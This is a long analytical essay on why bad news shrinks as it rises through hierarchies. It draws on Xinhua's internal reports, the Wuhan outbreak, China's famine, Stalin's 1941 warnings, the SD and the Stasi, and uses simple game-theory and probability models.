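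A story from the war in Ukraine shows how carefully writers judged what they could safely recommend. An academic told Kang about an expert whose internal report suggested that China's foreign minister call his Ukrainian counterpart. The call took place about a week later, and colleagues congratulated the expert in a group chat. One of them then said the expert should recommend a call between Xi and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The expert replied, "If I do that, I won't be able to write another report again." The story is secondhand, and the foreign minister might have called anyway. Still, the expert evidently expected to lose access for advice that went against Xi's partnership with Russia, even though colleagues had just praised much milder advice on the same subject.

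Hu Wei, a government adviser, bypassed the internal channel in March 2022. He thought China should side with Europe over the war in Ukraine but worried that his bosses would not approve an internal report saying so, even though such reports are meant to get around censorship. He published the argument online instead, reasoning that senior officials might notice it even if censors took it down. More than 100,000 people viewed the essay, and censors blocked it within hours.

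Meanwhile, the bulletins came to depend on the internet for their raw material. A 2014 data leak from the propaganda department of Jiujiang, a prefecture in southern China, shows how this worked. Xinhua's software searched more than 700 print publications and over 600 websites and forums for mentions of a locality. In one October week, it found 1,576 items on Jiujiang. It could score items as positive, neutral or negative so that officials could look at the negative ones first. But the software can only count posts that haven't been deleted, and Xi put millions of censors to work removing "online rumors." MERICS (2024), a German research institute on China, finds restrictions in nearly every field of online information, although material people need in daily life remains widely available. A bulletin based on the remaining posts might be quite reliable on hospital queues but much less reliable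 on anything political.

### Xinhua's reports from Wuhan

On December 30, 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent urgent notices asking the city's main hospitals to report cases of unexplained pneumonia and to keep quiet about it. The notices leaked online. Late that evening, George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control, learned of the outbreak from social media rather than the national disease reporting network.

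According to Oxford University Press' *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), adapted from a book by the political scientist Dali Yang, the Wuhan police announced on January 1 that they had punished eight "rumormongers" for saying that SARS or a similar virus was causing the outbreak. State television broadcast the news the next day. Xinhua reporter Liao Jun also covered the eight, who according to Kang were doctors warning each other in online chats. Liao's public dispatches assured readers that the disease did not spread from person to person.

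Liao told senior officials in confidence that a mysterious and dangerous disease had appeared, and she alerted them to the leaked notices. Yang told Kang that Liao's reports nevertheless lulled officials into thinking the outbreak was under control. Kang does not explain how, but a reader in Beijing could have taken the notices to mean that the city was already counting its cases, and the police announcement to mean that it was dealing with rumors.

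The story about the eight also discouraged others from speaking up, including doctors, who were the most likely to notice that the official account was wrong. On January 3 staff at one Wuhan hospital identified an infected family of three, none of whom had been to the seafood market that officials treated as the source. On January 5 the health commission still reported "no clear evidence" of spread between people. On January 7 Xi gave "requirements" for handling the outbreak, but the authorities have never published them. The public learned on January 20 that the virus passed between people, and the government sealed off Wuhan three days later.

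Xinhua does not deserve most of the blame for the delay. Yang (2026) argues in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* that officials had clinical findings and several genome sequences by early January, but gave too much weight to the market and too little to spread between people. Meanwhile, local authorities tried to manage the outbreak quietly and punished clinicians who talked. A blunter internal report might have made no difference. Liao's reports are state secrets, so outsiders cannot check how strongly she worded them. Xi admitted in February 2020 to "confusion and disorder" in some places, but Yang is not optimistic about the reforms that followed. They focused on laws, technology and lines of command, and did not change the incentives that had made local officials keep quiet.

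### Whether the system still works

Kang concludes from Wuhan that tighter public controls make internal reports both more valuable and harder to research. The reports become more valuable because leaders have fewer other ways to find out what is happening. They become harder to research because their writers rely on sources who are willing to talk, and on newspapers and websites where they can check claims. Liao's two jobs conflicted in Wuhan, since her public story about the eight helped silence people whose knowledge she needed for her confidential reports.

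Dimitrov takes a more favorable view and thinks the bulletins remain indispensable to the leadership. The main evidence is that central leaders wrote instructions on 4,557 of Xinhua's internal reports in 2011, about a dozen a day, up from 1,460 in 2005. Dimitrov adds that attention has grown since. State Media Monitor's *Xinhua News Agency* (2026) finds that Xinhua still has a department writing for officials at different levels and still describes itself as the leadership's eyes and ears. Xinhua's 2026 budget also includes a reminder to staff that they are party people before they are Xinhua people.

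These figures are good evidence that leaders read the reports, but they are little help in judging whether the reports are honest, because a leader can write on a flattering report as easily as on an alarming one. Both counts also date from before Xi took power. Kang's interviews are more recent and deal directly with honesty, but they cover only a dozen people, who may have been unusually frustrated. Most likely, bad news about a polluting factory still reaches leaders while bad news about Xi's own decisions does not, which would make the two accounts compatible. No outsider can confirm this without seeing the bulletins.

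In July 2024 *The Beijing News* reported that tanker trucks were carrying fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned in between. By the end of August the authorities had arrested two drivers, penalized three companies and drafted new rules. The newspaper called the practice an open secret, and Dimitrov strongly suspects that internal bulletins had covered it months or even years earlier, which historians may eventually be able to check. If the bulletins did cover it, the reporters had done their job, but officials who knew about the practice let it continue until the public found out.

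## Why bad news shrinks as it moves up a hierarchy

The 1953 regulation let Xinhua's reporters send news about county officials straight to Beijing. In most large organizations, someone who notices a problem has to tell a manager, who may or may not tell the next one. In the 1960s the economists Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs studied such chains, assuming that officials act at least partly in their own interest. Downs called the loss of orders on their way down "authority leakage." An article on the economics website Econlib calls the loss of information on its way up "information leakage."

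### How much each layer removes

If *k* managers stand between the person who saw a problem and the leader, and each independently passes on a bad report with probability *p*, the report reaches the leader with probability *p*^*k*. With five managers and *p* = 0.8, that is about 0.33. Most people would probably consider a manager who passes on four bad reports out of five fairly honest, but the leader hears about only one problem in three. For the leader to hear about nine in ten, each manager would have to pass on about 98 percent.

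Managers can also pass on every report but soften it. If each manager lowers a severity rating *s* by a fraction *d*, the rating after *k* managers is *s*(1 − *d*)^*k*. Suppose an engineer rates a problem 9 out of 10 and each manager lowers the rating by 15 percent. The rating falls to 7.65 after the first manager, about 6.5 after the second and about 4 after the fifth. If the company investigates only problems rated 7 or above, it will not investigate this one once two managers have passed it on.

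Filtering also makes silence less reassuring to a leader. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 situations involve a serious problem and that nobody raises false alarms. With the five managers above, the leader learns of about 33 of the serious situations and hears nothing about the other 67 or the 900 in which all is well. When the leader hears nothing, the chance of a serious problem is therefore 67 in 967, or about 7 percent, which is not much lower than the original 10 percent. If every report got through, hearing nothing would mean there was no serious problem.

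The assumption that managers decide independently is probably wrong, since they tend to find the same subjects awkward. Suppose they all pass on everything about the same half of subjects and only 60 percent of reports about the rest. Each manager still passes on 80 percent on average. The leader now hears more bad news overall, 54 percent, but this includes all the news about the easy subjects and only 8 percent of the news about the awkward ones. Because plenty of bad news still arrives about the easy subjects, the leader could easily believe that the system works.

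Bad news can shrink on its way up without anyone lying. Econlib describes a team that summarizes its opinion for a manager, who summarizes it again for a vice president. Each summary drops details, and the vice president can't easily clear up a misunderstanding because the experts are not in the conversation. The Soviet police compilers in the Urals lost facts in much the same way, apparently without falsifying any.

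### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when they have almost nothing to lose. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, short for keeping "mum about undesirable messages." Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser tested it in 1970 by giving participants good or bad news to pass on. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they designed the experiment to rule out other reasons for keeping quiet, such as the participant's relationship with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. Even so, participants were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news.

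Later experiments found much the same. For a 2008 dissertation, Dibble had 165 people tell a partner about a high or low score on a fake test. They shared good news faster than bad, whether the partner was a close friend or a stranger. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment with 309 people who had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news, regardless of the medium. Their reluctance seemed to come more from a private fear of upsetting the recipient than from concern about how they would look.

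In another experiment, researchers "lost" postcards on public transportation in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, each with a message that was good or bad for the addressee. According to *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, people returned more of the cards with good news in every city except Madrid, but only when the message was important. This is worrying because it suggests that people may not make an exception for serious matters.

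The stakes in these experiments were tiny and nobody's career was involved, so they do not establish the value of *p* in a real company. They do suggest that *p* is below 1 even when people have no promotion to consider.

### When a manager and a leader want different things

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and that the recipient cannot check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. In their model, one person knows something, another has to decide what to do about it, and the two disagree somewhat about the best decision.

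Suppose problems range evenly in severity from 0 to 10. The leader wants the response to match the severity, so that a 6 gets a response of 6. The manager has a product launch to protect and always wants the response to be one point lower. If the leader believed every number, the manager would report a 6 as a 5. The leader knows this and would add the point back, so the manager would have to go lower still, and soon the exact numbers would mean nothing.

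The manager can still say credibly whether the problem is above or below 7. The leader assumes the average for whichever range the manager reports, and so responds at 3.5 to "below 7" and at 8.5 to "above 7." A manager who sees a problem of exactly 7 wants a response of 6, halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either message. The manager prefers the lower response for any milder problem and the higher response for any worse one, so telling the truth is the manager's best choice in both cases.

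The leader in this model is not misled on average but loses much of the detail, since a 6.9 gets the same response as a 1. The loss is greater when the manager's and leader's interests are further apart. If the manager wants a response only half a point lower than the leader does, the reports can have three grades. If the manager wants it 2.5 points lower or more, the leader learns nothing from the reports.

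A manager can't easily change the contents of a report that someone can check, such as a server log or a complaint posted online, but can leave it out. The cheap talk model therefore describes such reports poorly.

### Complaints that never reached the province

In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Pan and Chen measured this kind of omission at one level of the Chinese state. They used emails leaked in December 2014 from the propaganda department of a prefecture, the level of government below the province. Its staff searched the internet for residents' complaints and put the important ones in regular reports. Some reports stayed inside the prefecture, while others went to the province with a subject line asking provincial leaders to inspect them, so Pan and Chen could compare what the department had noticed with what it passed on. From January to November 2014, the department recorded 1,412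 different complaints and sent 590 of them (about 42 percent) to the province.

| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Complaints recorded | Sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's own government | 78 | 17 (22%) |
| Counties where at least two prefecture leaders were born or had worked | 187 | 71 (38%) |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 (50%) |

The department told the province that residents of one county had accused a police chief of torturing suspects into confessing. It did not mention a complaint that about ten city-management officers in another county had severely beaten citizens.

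Pan and Chen tested more innocent explanations for the pattern, such as the department sending up only matters that needed provincial action or affected many people. Complaints against the prefecture were still about 21 percentage points less likely to be sent up. The evidence that leaders protected counties they had ties to is weaker, with a gap of about 11 points that is significant only at the 10 percent level. The department also favored mildly worded complaints over angry ones, and complaints from one household over those that many people shared. Provincial leaders looking for problems would have wanted the reverse. Only 20 of the 643 reports in the archive rated the public mood as negative, and all 20 softened the rating with a phrase such as "tending toward the negative."

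The department only had to omit complaints, not falsify anything. It could not hide most of them from the public, because 84 percent had appeared on websites that the prefecture could not censor. Provincial staff could have read them there but evidently did not. Omission is hard to punish, because a department that regularly sends accurate reports has technically done its job. The department head also depended on the prefecture's leaders for promotion, not on the provincial propaganda department. Pan and Chen add that superiors may tolerate this arrangement if better monitoring would cost too much, since they can plead ignorance when a scandal breaks.

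The study covers one prefecture and one channel, and Pan and Chen do not know what officials told the province by phone. Nobody checked whether the complaints were true. Seventeen complaints against the prefecture did reach the province, so it could have learned that residents were accusing the prefecture's leaders of wrongdoing, but it would have had a poor idea of how many residents were doing so. The 22 percent is therefore not the chance that the province knew anything at all.

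### Telling the boss what the boss believes

Managers may distort reports even if they do not care what the leader decides. "A Theory of 'Yes Men'," a 1993 paper by the economist Canice Prendergast, describes workers whose bosses have no objective way to grade their findings. The boss instead judges workers by how close their findings come to the boss's own opinion. Workers who realize this shift their reports toward what they think the boss believes.

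For instance, a worker whose evidence suggests a severity of 8, and who thinks the boss expects a 4, might split the difference and report a 6. A boss who knew exactly what the worker was doing could work back to 8. But the boss doesn't know what the worker thought the boss expected, so some of the information is lost. In this model, a boss who allows for flattery is less well informed but doesn't make systematic errors in one direction.

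Workers have more reason to behave this way when nobody can measure their performance. According to another Econlib article, on Tullock's account of bureaucracy, supervisors without profits and losses to go by promote people for flattery, seniority and popularity. Companies do have profits and losses, but these are a poor measure of whether a safety team has done its job, because they look the same whether the team did good work or was lucky.

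### Grain reports in China's famine

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016, preliminary draft) applies Prendergast's idea to the Chinese famine of 1959–1961, which killed between 16 and 30 million people. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for rapid industrialization, and expected enormous harvests as well. Local officials competed to report them. Between July 12 and September 5, 1958, the highest claimed rice yield rose eighteenfold. Shandong province reported 50 million tons of grain but had grown about 12 million. All 22 provinces with available figures exaggerated their harvests, from Jilin, which did so least, at 13 percent, upward.

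The leaders knew that the figures were too high. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, reduced them to allow for exaggeration and told Mao to expect 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst. The harvest was 200 million. The boss in Prendergast's model avoids systematic errors because he knows how much workers distort their reports, but Tan did not know how much his were distorted. Fan and colleagues suspect that wishful thinking also kept Mao from discounting the reports enough.

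Fan and colleagues compared two flows of grain in each province from 1954 to 1966 to work out who knew about the famine. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send elsewhere. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain they collected to return to peasants who needed it. In 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse famine returned more grain to their peasants, so officials there evidently knew what was happening. The central government did not take less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961, and by most of the paper's measures it took more from them in 1959. Yet it had eased its demands on flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956, which suggests it could respond to a shortage it knew about.

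Some officials kept two sets of figures. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised his provincial directors to report whatever farm statistics would please their local leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case the central government asked for them.

The study makes a stronger case that provincial officials knew about the famine than that Mao did not. A government that fails to act may be ignorant, or it may have decided not to help. Fan and colleagues argue against the second explanation on the grounds that Mao's power rested on the peasants and that he reversed course once he understood how bad things were. But the historian Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writes that Mao received many reports about conditions in the countryside and pushed for even more grain. In March 1959 Mao ordered the party to take up to a third of the grain. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining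 the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, uses documents from Chinese state archives to argue that the failure of the Great Leap was soon evident and that people deliberately ignored it. Dimitrov also found that Xinhua's *Internal Reference* was full of reports of famine and shortages in these years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing had no other source of information.

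The comparison with the floods is weaker than it looks, because nobody in Beijing had caused the floods, while admitting to a famine meant admitting that Mao's policy had failed. The best evidence of ignorance may be that China planted about 10 percent less land with grain in 1959, after Mao suggested resting the soil. Even a leader who did not care whether peasants starved would have had little reason to cut planting if he knew the harvest was short.

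Some of the warnings were probably lost and others overruled. Fan and colleagues mention a few local officials who reported grain shortages to the central government in 1959. The government told them to find their own solutions. Several months later they reported that the problem was under control, although the famine had become worse.

Another explanation depends much less on flattery. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* finds that regions that grew more food per person in 1959 had higher death rates, the opposite of the usual pattern. It attributes this to a planned economy that could not easily collect and respond to new information when harvests fell. Such a system would take too much grain from productive regions even if every official were honest. Fan and colleagues reply that grain procurement was unresponsive only in 1959 and 1960 and adjusted to local harvests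 in the years before and after.

### When fear leaves a ruler less secure

The economist Ronald Wintrobe, who named the dictator's dilemma in 1998, concluded that the more power dictators have, the more reason they have to be afraid, because frightened people hide what they think. Gehlbach and colleagues begin with the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu, who stepped onto a balcony in December 1989 expecting a friendly crowd. The crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

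In their model, a repressive state can also put down a challenge more easily because it already has the security forces, a factor Wintrobe's conclusion leaves out. The ruler and the opposition both see whether the public appears supportive, but neither knows whether the support is real. The ruler then decides whether to mobilize the security forces. If the ruler doesn't mobilize them, the opposition can challenge, and it wins if the ruler is truly unpopular.

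Let *a* be the chance that the ruler is popular, before anyone observes the public's behavior, and *q* the chance that a discontented public pretends to be content. If the public appears supportive, the chance that the ruler is popular becomes *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*). More repression raises *q*, so apparent support is weaker evidence of popularity. The table shows an example with invented numbers, in which *a* is 40 percent and the opposition loses the equivalent of 30 percent of the value of holding power by mounting a challenge.

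| | Mild repression | Moderate repression | Severe repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a discontented public feigns support (*q*) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Cost of mobilizing, as a share of what power is worth | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that the ruler is popular, given visible support | 77% | 57% | 43% |
| What the ruler does | Does not mobilize | Does not mobilize | Mobilizes |
| What the opposition does | Does not challenge | Challenges | Does not challenge |
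| Chance that the ruler falls | 0 | 43% | 0 |

Under mild repression the ruler faces no dilemma, because visible support is believable enough to deter the opposition. When people openly show their discontent, the ruler knows to mobilize, so there is no dilemma at any level of repression. The dilemma begins when repression makes visible support too doubtful to deter a challenge, in this example once *q* passes about 29 percent. A moderately repressive ruler then does best by gambling that the support is real, and sometimes loses. A severely repressive ruler stays safe by mobilizing, often unnecessarily. The gamble arises only if the ruler was not very likely to be popular to begin with. Wintrobe's claim therefore holds for part of the range of repression.

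A ruler can ease the dilemma by holding elections that are partly rigged but still possible to lose, because winning one is some evidence of popularity. In the version they published in 2026, Gehlbach and colleagues stress that such elections can lead to more repression, since the ruler loses less by frightening people. This happens when building a repressive state is neither very easy nor very hard. When it is easy, elections can reduce repression.

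The model doesn't include officials, so it cannot explain why a subordinate who knows about a problem fails to report it. It also assumes that whatever frightens people makes them easier for the ruler to deal with. An executive who frightens staff silences them too, but has no security forces, and engineers' fear of mentioning a software flaw doesn't make it easier to fix. Fear is therefore probably a worse tradeoff for a company than for a dictatorship.

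The dictator's dilemma may also get worse over time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a ruler whose repression removes immediate threats but makes losing power more dangerous. The ruler then picks subordinates more for loyalty than for competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. Repression and bad decisions reinforce each other until even a rational ruler ends up in what Egorov and Sonin call an informational bubble. If they are right, a leader cannot treat *p* as fixed, because it depends partly on whom the leader has promoted.

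### Units that live on threats

Some offices, like the Soviet district police, gain from making a danger look bigger. A corporate security team asking for more staff has a milder form of the same incentive. The economist Breton assumes that bureaucrats try to enlarge their bureaus and therefore withhold or alter information on its way up, so that their superiors think well of them. Miller and Moe discuss a related model by William Niskanen, in which an agency gets a bigger budget than society needs because it has an effective monopoly on information about its true costs. Neither model is specifically about threats, but an office that is the only source of information about a danger has a similar monopoly.

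Exaggeration compounds at each layer, just as softening does. If each manager adds 15 percent, a problem that deserves a 5 reaches 7.6 at the third manager and sets off an alarm. Silence, however, is more reassuring from a unit that exaggerates than from one that softens. Suppose a unit reports every serious problem but also raises an alarm in 30 percent of the cases where nothing is wrong. If the chance of a serious problem again starts at 10 percent, an alarm raises it only to 27 percent, while silence lowers it to zero.

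In the cheap talk model, a manager who wants the response to be one point higher than the leader does can credibly report only whether a problem's severity is above or below 3. The leader answers every report above 3 with a 6.5, which is too much for a 4 and too little for a 9. Because the leader knows about the manager's bias, the model does not predict overreaction on average, but the worst problems get the same response as moderate ones.

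Under Prendergast's theory, yes men should exaggerate threats to a boss who is already worried and play them down to one who is not. Under Breton's, bureaucrats should exaggerate threats whenever doing so helps their bureau grow. In the Soviet evidence, informants who listened for their superiors' current worries fit Prendergast's theory, and the Urals police offices fit Breton's. The experiments on reluctance suggest that threats go unreported instead, because someone who hates to upset the recipient would rather not raise an alarm at all.

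The dictator's dilemma predicts a different kind of overreaction. A severely repressive ruler mobilizes against nonexistent threats out of uncertainty, even though no one has exaggerated. A security service that benefits from mobilization would presumably be willing to leave the ruler uncertain.

A leader who knows only that reports are distorted cannot tell whether to correct them upward or downward. If a risk rating reaches the leader as a 6 after two managers each lowered it by 15 percent because they wanted a product to launch, the engineer's original rating was 8.3. If they each raised it by 15 percent because they wanted a larger security budget, the original was 4.5.

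## How a leader's reactions change what gets reported

A manager deciding whether to pass on bad news will usually think about what happened to the last person who did, so how much bad news reaches a leader depends partly on how the leader reacts to it. Suppose the leader who was hearing 33 percent of bad reports through five managers punishes one messenger. The managers all hear about it, and each now passes on only 60 percent of bad reports instead of 80. About 8 percent now reach the leader, who hears of far fewer problems and could easily conclude that the punishment worked.

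Milder reactions also affect what people report. Someone whose careful reports never get an answer will probably put less work into the next one, and a promotion for a cheerful report gives its writer a strong reason to write another.

This loop can break down if writers stop telling the truth, if leaders stop reading, or if leaders read a report, believe it and still do nothing. More honest reports would fix only the first problem.

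### Stalin and the warnings of June 1941

On June 16, 1941, Soviet intelligence in Berlin cabled Moscow that, according to a source in the German Air Ministry, Germany was ready to attack the Soviet Union despite their nonaggression pact. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the state security ministry, wrote in a 1970 memoir, translated as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), that Stalin summoned him and the minister, Vsevolod Merkulov, to the Kremlin on June 17. Stalin asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin replied that he was a well-informed German who opposed fascism, and that there was no reason to doubt him. After a long pause, Stalin said, "Disinformation! You are free to go."

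According to *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (Roberts, 2018), Stalin also wrote on an intelligence briefing that the Luftwaffe source was a disinformer, adding an obscenity about the source's mother. Fitin left the meeting wondering whether his agent had made a mistake. He and Merkulov cabled Berlin to check the report, but Germany attacked on June 22 before they had an answer. Fitin remembered the original message as naming that date. An endnote to the memoir quotes the message as saying only that a strike could come at any time, so he may have remembered it as more precise than it was.

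Fitin had good reason to be afraid. In 1938 and 1939 Moscow had recalled almost all its foreign intelligence chiefs and jailed or shot many of them. Partly because of this, Fitin was running the service within a year of joining it. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of David Murphy's book of the same name, compares two heads of military intelligence. Ivan Proskurov insisted on telling Stalin the truth, lost his job in 1940 and was shot in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's views, and his career prospered.

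An ambitious officer would have concluded that candor was dangerous, but Proskurov's candor may not have been what killed him. He was an air force officer, and the police arrested many air force commanders in the summer of 1941. HistoryNet (2006) suggests that readers who know the scholarship will find Murphy's research thin.

Warnings kept coming after Stalin's outburst. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian list of archival documents, includes a June 19 telegram in which the Soviet envoy in Hungary described German preparations for an attack. On June 20, according to the Presidential Library, Merkulov's state security ministry sent the leadership an informant's report on German military plans. Stalin had dismissed Merkulov from the room three days earlier. Roberts concludes that Stalin disliked such information but neither stopped it nor insisted that it match his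 opinions.

Fear is easier to see in the conclusions officials drew than in the information they reported. Anderson (2000), reviewing Gabriel Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*, notes that reports often combined very accurate intelligence about German deployments with soothing predictions. On June 2 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, gave Stalin a detailed account of the German forces near the border, but added that Germany would probably attack only after making a deal with Britain, which fitted Stalin's own suspicions.

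Golikov's figures were also reassuring. An account of June 21 on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says he estimated that at most 122 German divisions faced the Soviet Union and as many as 126 faced Britain. About 200 divisions actually faced the Soviet Union, 154 of them German. Ivan Maisky, the ambassador in London, wrote on June 21 that he still considered an attack unlikely, even though the British had given him intelligence on the German buildup. When Vladimir Dekanozov, the ambassador in Berlin, finally warned that an invasion was imminent, Stalin remarked that Dekanozov was not clever enough to have worked that out.

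That evening the army's two top commanders, Semyon Timoshenko and Georgy Zhukov, came to Stalin's office. They thought an attack was coming but assumed he knew something they didn't. Zhukov later recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong might "be taken to have coffee with Beria" before leaving the building.

Stalin's views also affected people who never met him. *Первые дни войны по документам Центрального архива ФСБ России*, Khristoforov's study based on Soviet security archives, describes how air force units in the Baltic region received an order at about three in the morning on June 22 to go to full readiness and take off at once. Half an hour later the regional commander canceled the order, fearing a German provocation, and German bombers caught the planes on the ground. The region lost 133 aircraft that day. This account comes from the criminal case against the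 region's air commander, who had an interest in blaming someone else, but the reasoning it attributes to the regional commander, his superior, was exactly Stalin's.

### Mao and the letter at Lushan

In April 1959, with the Great Leap Forward already in trouble, Mao wrote to officials down to the level of village production teams, asking them to tell the truth about what they could grow. He evidently knew they had not been doing so. In July the leadership met at Lushan, partly to correct the campaign's excesses. On July 14 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements and then criticized its exaggeration and fanaticism.

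Mao had Peng's letter printed and distributed at the meeting, and on July 23 he attacked it in a speech. Peng lost his post, and the party then targeted more than three million officials and party members in a campaign against "right opportunists". After that, officials probably put very little trust in Mao's April request for honesty. Peng was a marshal who had commanded China's forces in Korea. If he could be punished for sending Mao a polite letter, a county official could hardly feel safe reporting that people were starving.

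The campaign also affected the journalists who wrote internal reports. For his famine history *Tombstone*, the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng interviewed a former Xinhua reporter who had been based in Xinyang, one of the worst-hit prefectures. In the second half of 1959, the reporter looked out of a bus window and saw one corpse after another in the ditches. He had also seen what happened to people who told the truth, so he did not dare to write an internal report.

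One reporter's silence does not show that the bulletins as a whole carried less bad news. Dimitrov found famine reports in *Internal Reference*, but his finding covers 1949 to 1964 as a whole and does not show whether such reports became rarer or milder after Lushan. Most likely, the effect varied by province and by how exposed the reporter felt. When news of the mass deaths in Xinyang reached Mao in late 1960, he blamed class enemies who had supposedly seized power in the countryside. Even an accurate report of the deaths could lead to the wrong remedy if its reader had already ruled out the policy as the cause.

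After Lushan, an official could not report an empty granary without making a political statement, because the report implied that somebody had taken too much grain. Even if Mao had said that he was punishing Peng's politics rather than his facts, the distinction would not have helped anyone lower down.

### The SD's reports from the Reich

The SD was the intelligence service of the SS, and from late 1939 it sent Nazi leaders a regular digest of public opinion called *Meldungen aus dem Reich* (Reports from the Reich). Otto Ohlendorf, who ran the office that compiled it, believed that a dictatorship without a free press needed someone to tell its leaders what people were complaining about. He was not a dissident; in 1941 and 1942 he commanded a unit that murdered about 90,000 people in the occupied Soviet Union, most of them Jews.

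The complaints grew worse after the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943. In April, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, complained in his diary that the SD was sending unsifted material to readers who lacked the political judgment to handle it. Others called the reports defeatist. In June the SD ended the general digest and began sending narrower reports to fewer people.

The SD's writers do not seem to have become much less frank. In November 1943 they told the Party Chancellery, the office of Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann, that criticism was coming from "wide circles of the population" as well as the usual grumblers, and that this pointed to "a certain reduction in trust in the leadership." German History in Documents and Images includes a translation of the report. Soviet compilers nearly always called such criticism isolated. The SD also explained that people resented the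 exceptions and "back doors" that let some escape the burdens of the war, a problem the leaders could have done something about even while losing the war.

In the summer of 1944, Bormann and Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labor organization, forbade their staff to work with the SD, and the regular national reports ended. The failure was mostly on the readers' side, and there is little sign that Hitler had ever read the reports.

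After the war, SD men had good reason to describe themselves as honest critics who were ignored, since it made them sound less powerful and less guilty. Their memoirs are therefore weaker evidence than the surviving reports, which do suggest that a service can stay fairly candid for a while after its readers turn against it. Ohlendorf's rank and his place in the SS probably gave him protection that a Xinhua reporter in Xinyang did not have.

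### What the Stasi told Honecker

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, began reporting regularly on popular mood after the uprising of June 17, 1953, which had caught it by surprise. In 1957 the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, complained that these reports were spreading enemy propaganda, and the ministry cut back on them. Under Erich Honecker, who replaced Ulbricht in 1971, Stasi minister Erich Mielke controlled what went to the leadership. Some reports on public mood seem never to have left the ministry.

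By the summer of 1989, thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary. On August 31, Stasi chief Erich Mielke asked his regional commanders whether another uprising like that of June 17, 1953, was about to break out. The colonel from Gera assured him that it would not, because they were there to prevent it. The general from Leipzig said that the mood was lousy but that power was firmly in their hands. Less than six weeks later, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass.

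The Stasi's written reports could be quite accurate. One from early September 1989 listed why people wanted to leave East Germany: shortages, poor services and medical care, limits on travel, and indifferent officials. Honecker said after his fall that he had never taken much notice of the Stasi's reports, because he could get everything in them from the Western media. He had an obvious motive for saying so, since it distanced him from the secret police. He was also ill for much of that summer. But if he was telling the truth, he disregarded the reports partly because they matched sources he had already decided to distrust.

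By late 1989, accurate reports would clearly not have been enough to solve East Germany's problems, even if Honecker had read and believed every one. People wanted to travel, but many of those allowed out would not have come back. They wanted better goods, but the country was deep in debt to Western banks. In October 1989 the head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, told Honecker's successor that just stopping the debt from growing would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30 percent the next year. The remaining option was mass repression, and Moscow was not going to send troops to help as it had in 1953.

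It might have been much more useful a few years earlier. Schürer had warned Honecker in the spring of 1988 and proposed spending cuts, but Honecker let his economics chief reject them. The government still had some choices then, though all of them were unpleasant.

Dimitrov argues that Bulgaria's regime foresaw 1989, and he told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the other Eastern European regimes did too. The evidence from East Germany seems more mixed. The leadership had an accurate list of grievances but got poor predictions from officers who did not want to tell Mielke that they might lose control.

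### In the leaders' defense

True warnings are easy to pick out once the attack has happened. By one count that Steury cites, Stalin received 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Steury objects that some of these weren't really warnings. For example, German troop movements in July 1940 were not necessarily related to an invasion.

Many warnings were wrong. Weapons and Warfare lists at least fourteen specific dates on which Stalin's sources had expected an attack, starting with March 1941, and nearly all of them had passed by June 21. Mobilizing for every one would have worn out his army and perhaps provoked the war he was trying to avoid. Germany also spread the story that its troop buildup was meant to extort concessions, and that an ultimatum would come before any attack. Many British officials believed this too, and some still believed it after they had decoded German war orders.

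Stalin also had reason to be suspicious of Britain, which did want to draw him into the war. When Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain in May 1941, the British spread rumors that he was trying to arrange an Anglo-German alliance against the Soviet Union. Roberts thinks the rumors backfired, because Stalin then refused to believe the British when they warned him about a real attack.

*Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, an interview on the website WW2History, describes warnings of a June attack alongside reports that dismissed them as British provocations, with Stalin's own agencies disagreeing about which to believe. He had little help in sorting this out, because the most important messages went straight to him and two colleagues.

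Discounting a biased source can be rational. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Stalin thought the chance of an attack that summer was 50 percent, and that a British-inspired source would warn of an attack 90 percent of the time if one was coming and 80 percent of the time if it wasn't. A warning from that source should raise his estimate only to about 53 percent. Now suppose a well-placed German would give a warning 80 percent of the time if an attack was coming and 20 percent of the time if it wasn't. That warning should raise his estimate to 80 percent. Because the source can matter this much, it made sense for Stalin to ask Fitin who the source was, and very little sense to ignore the answer.

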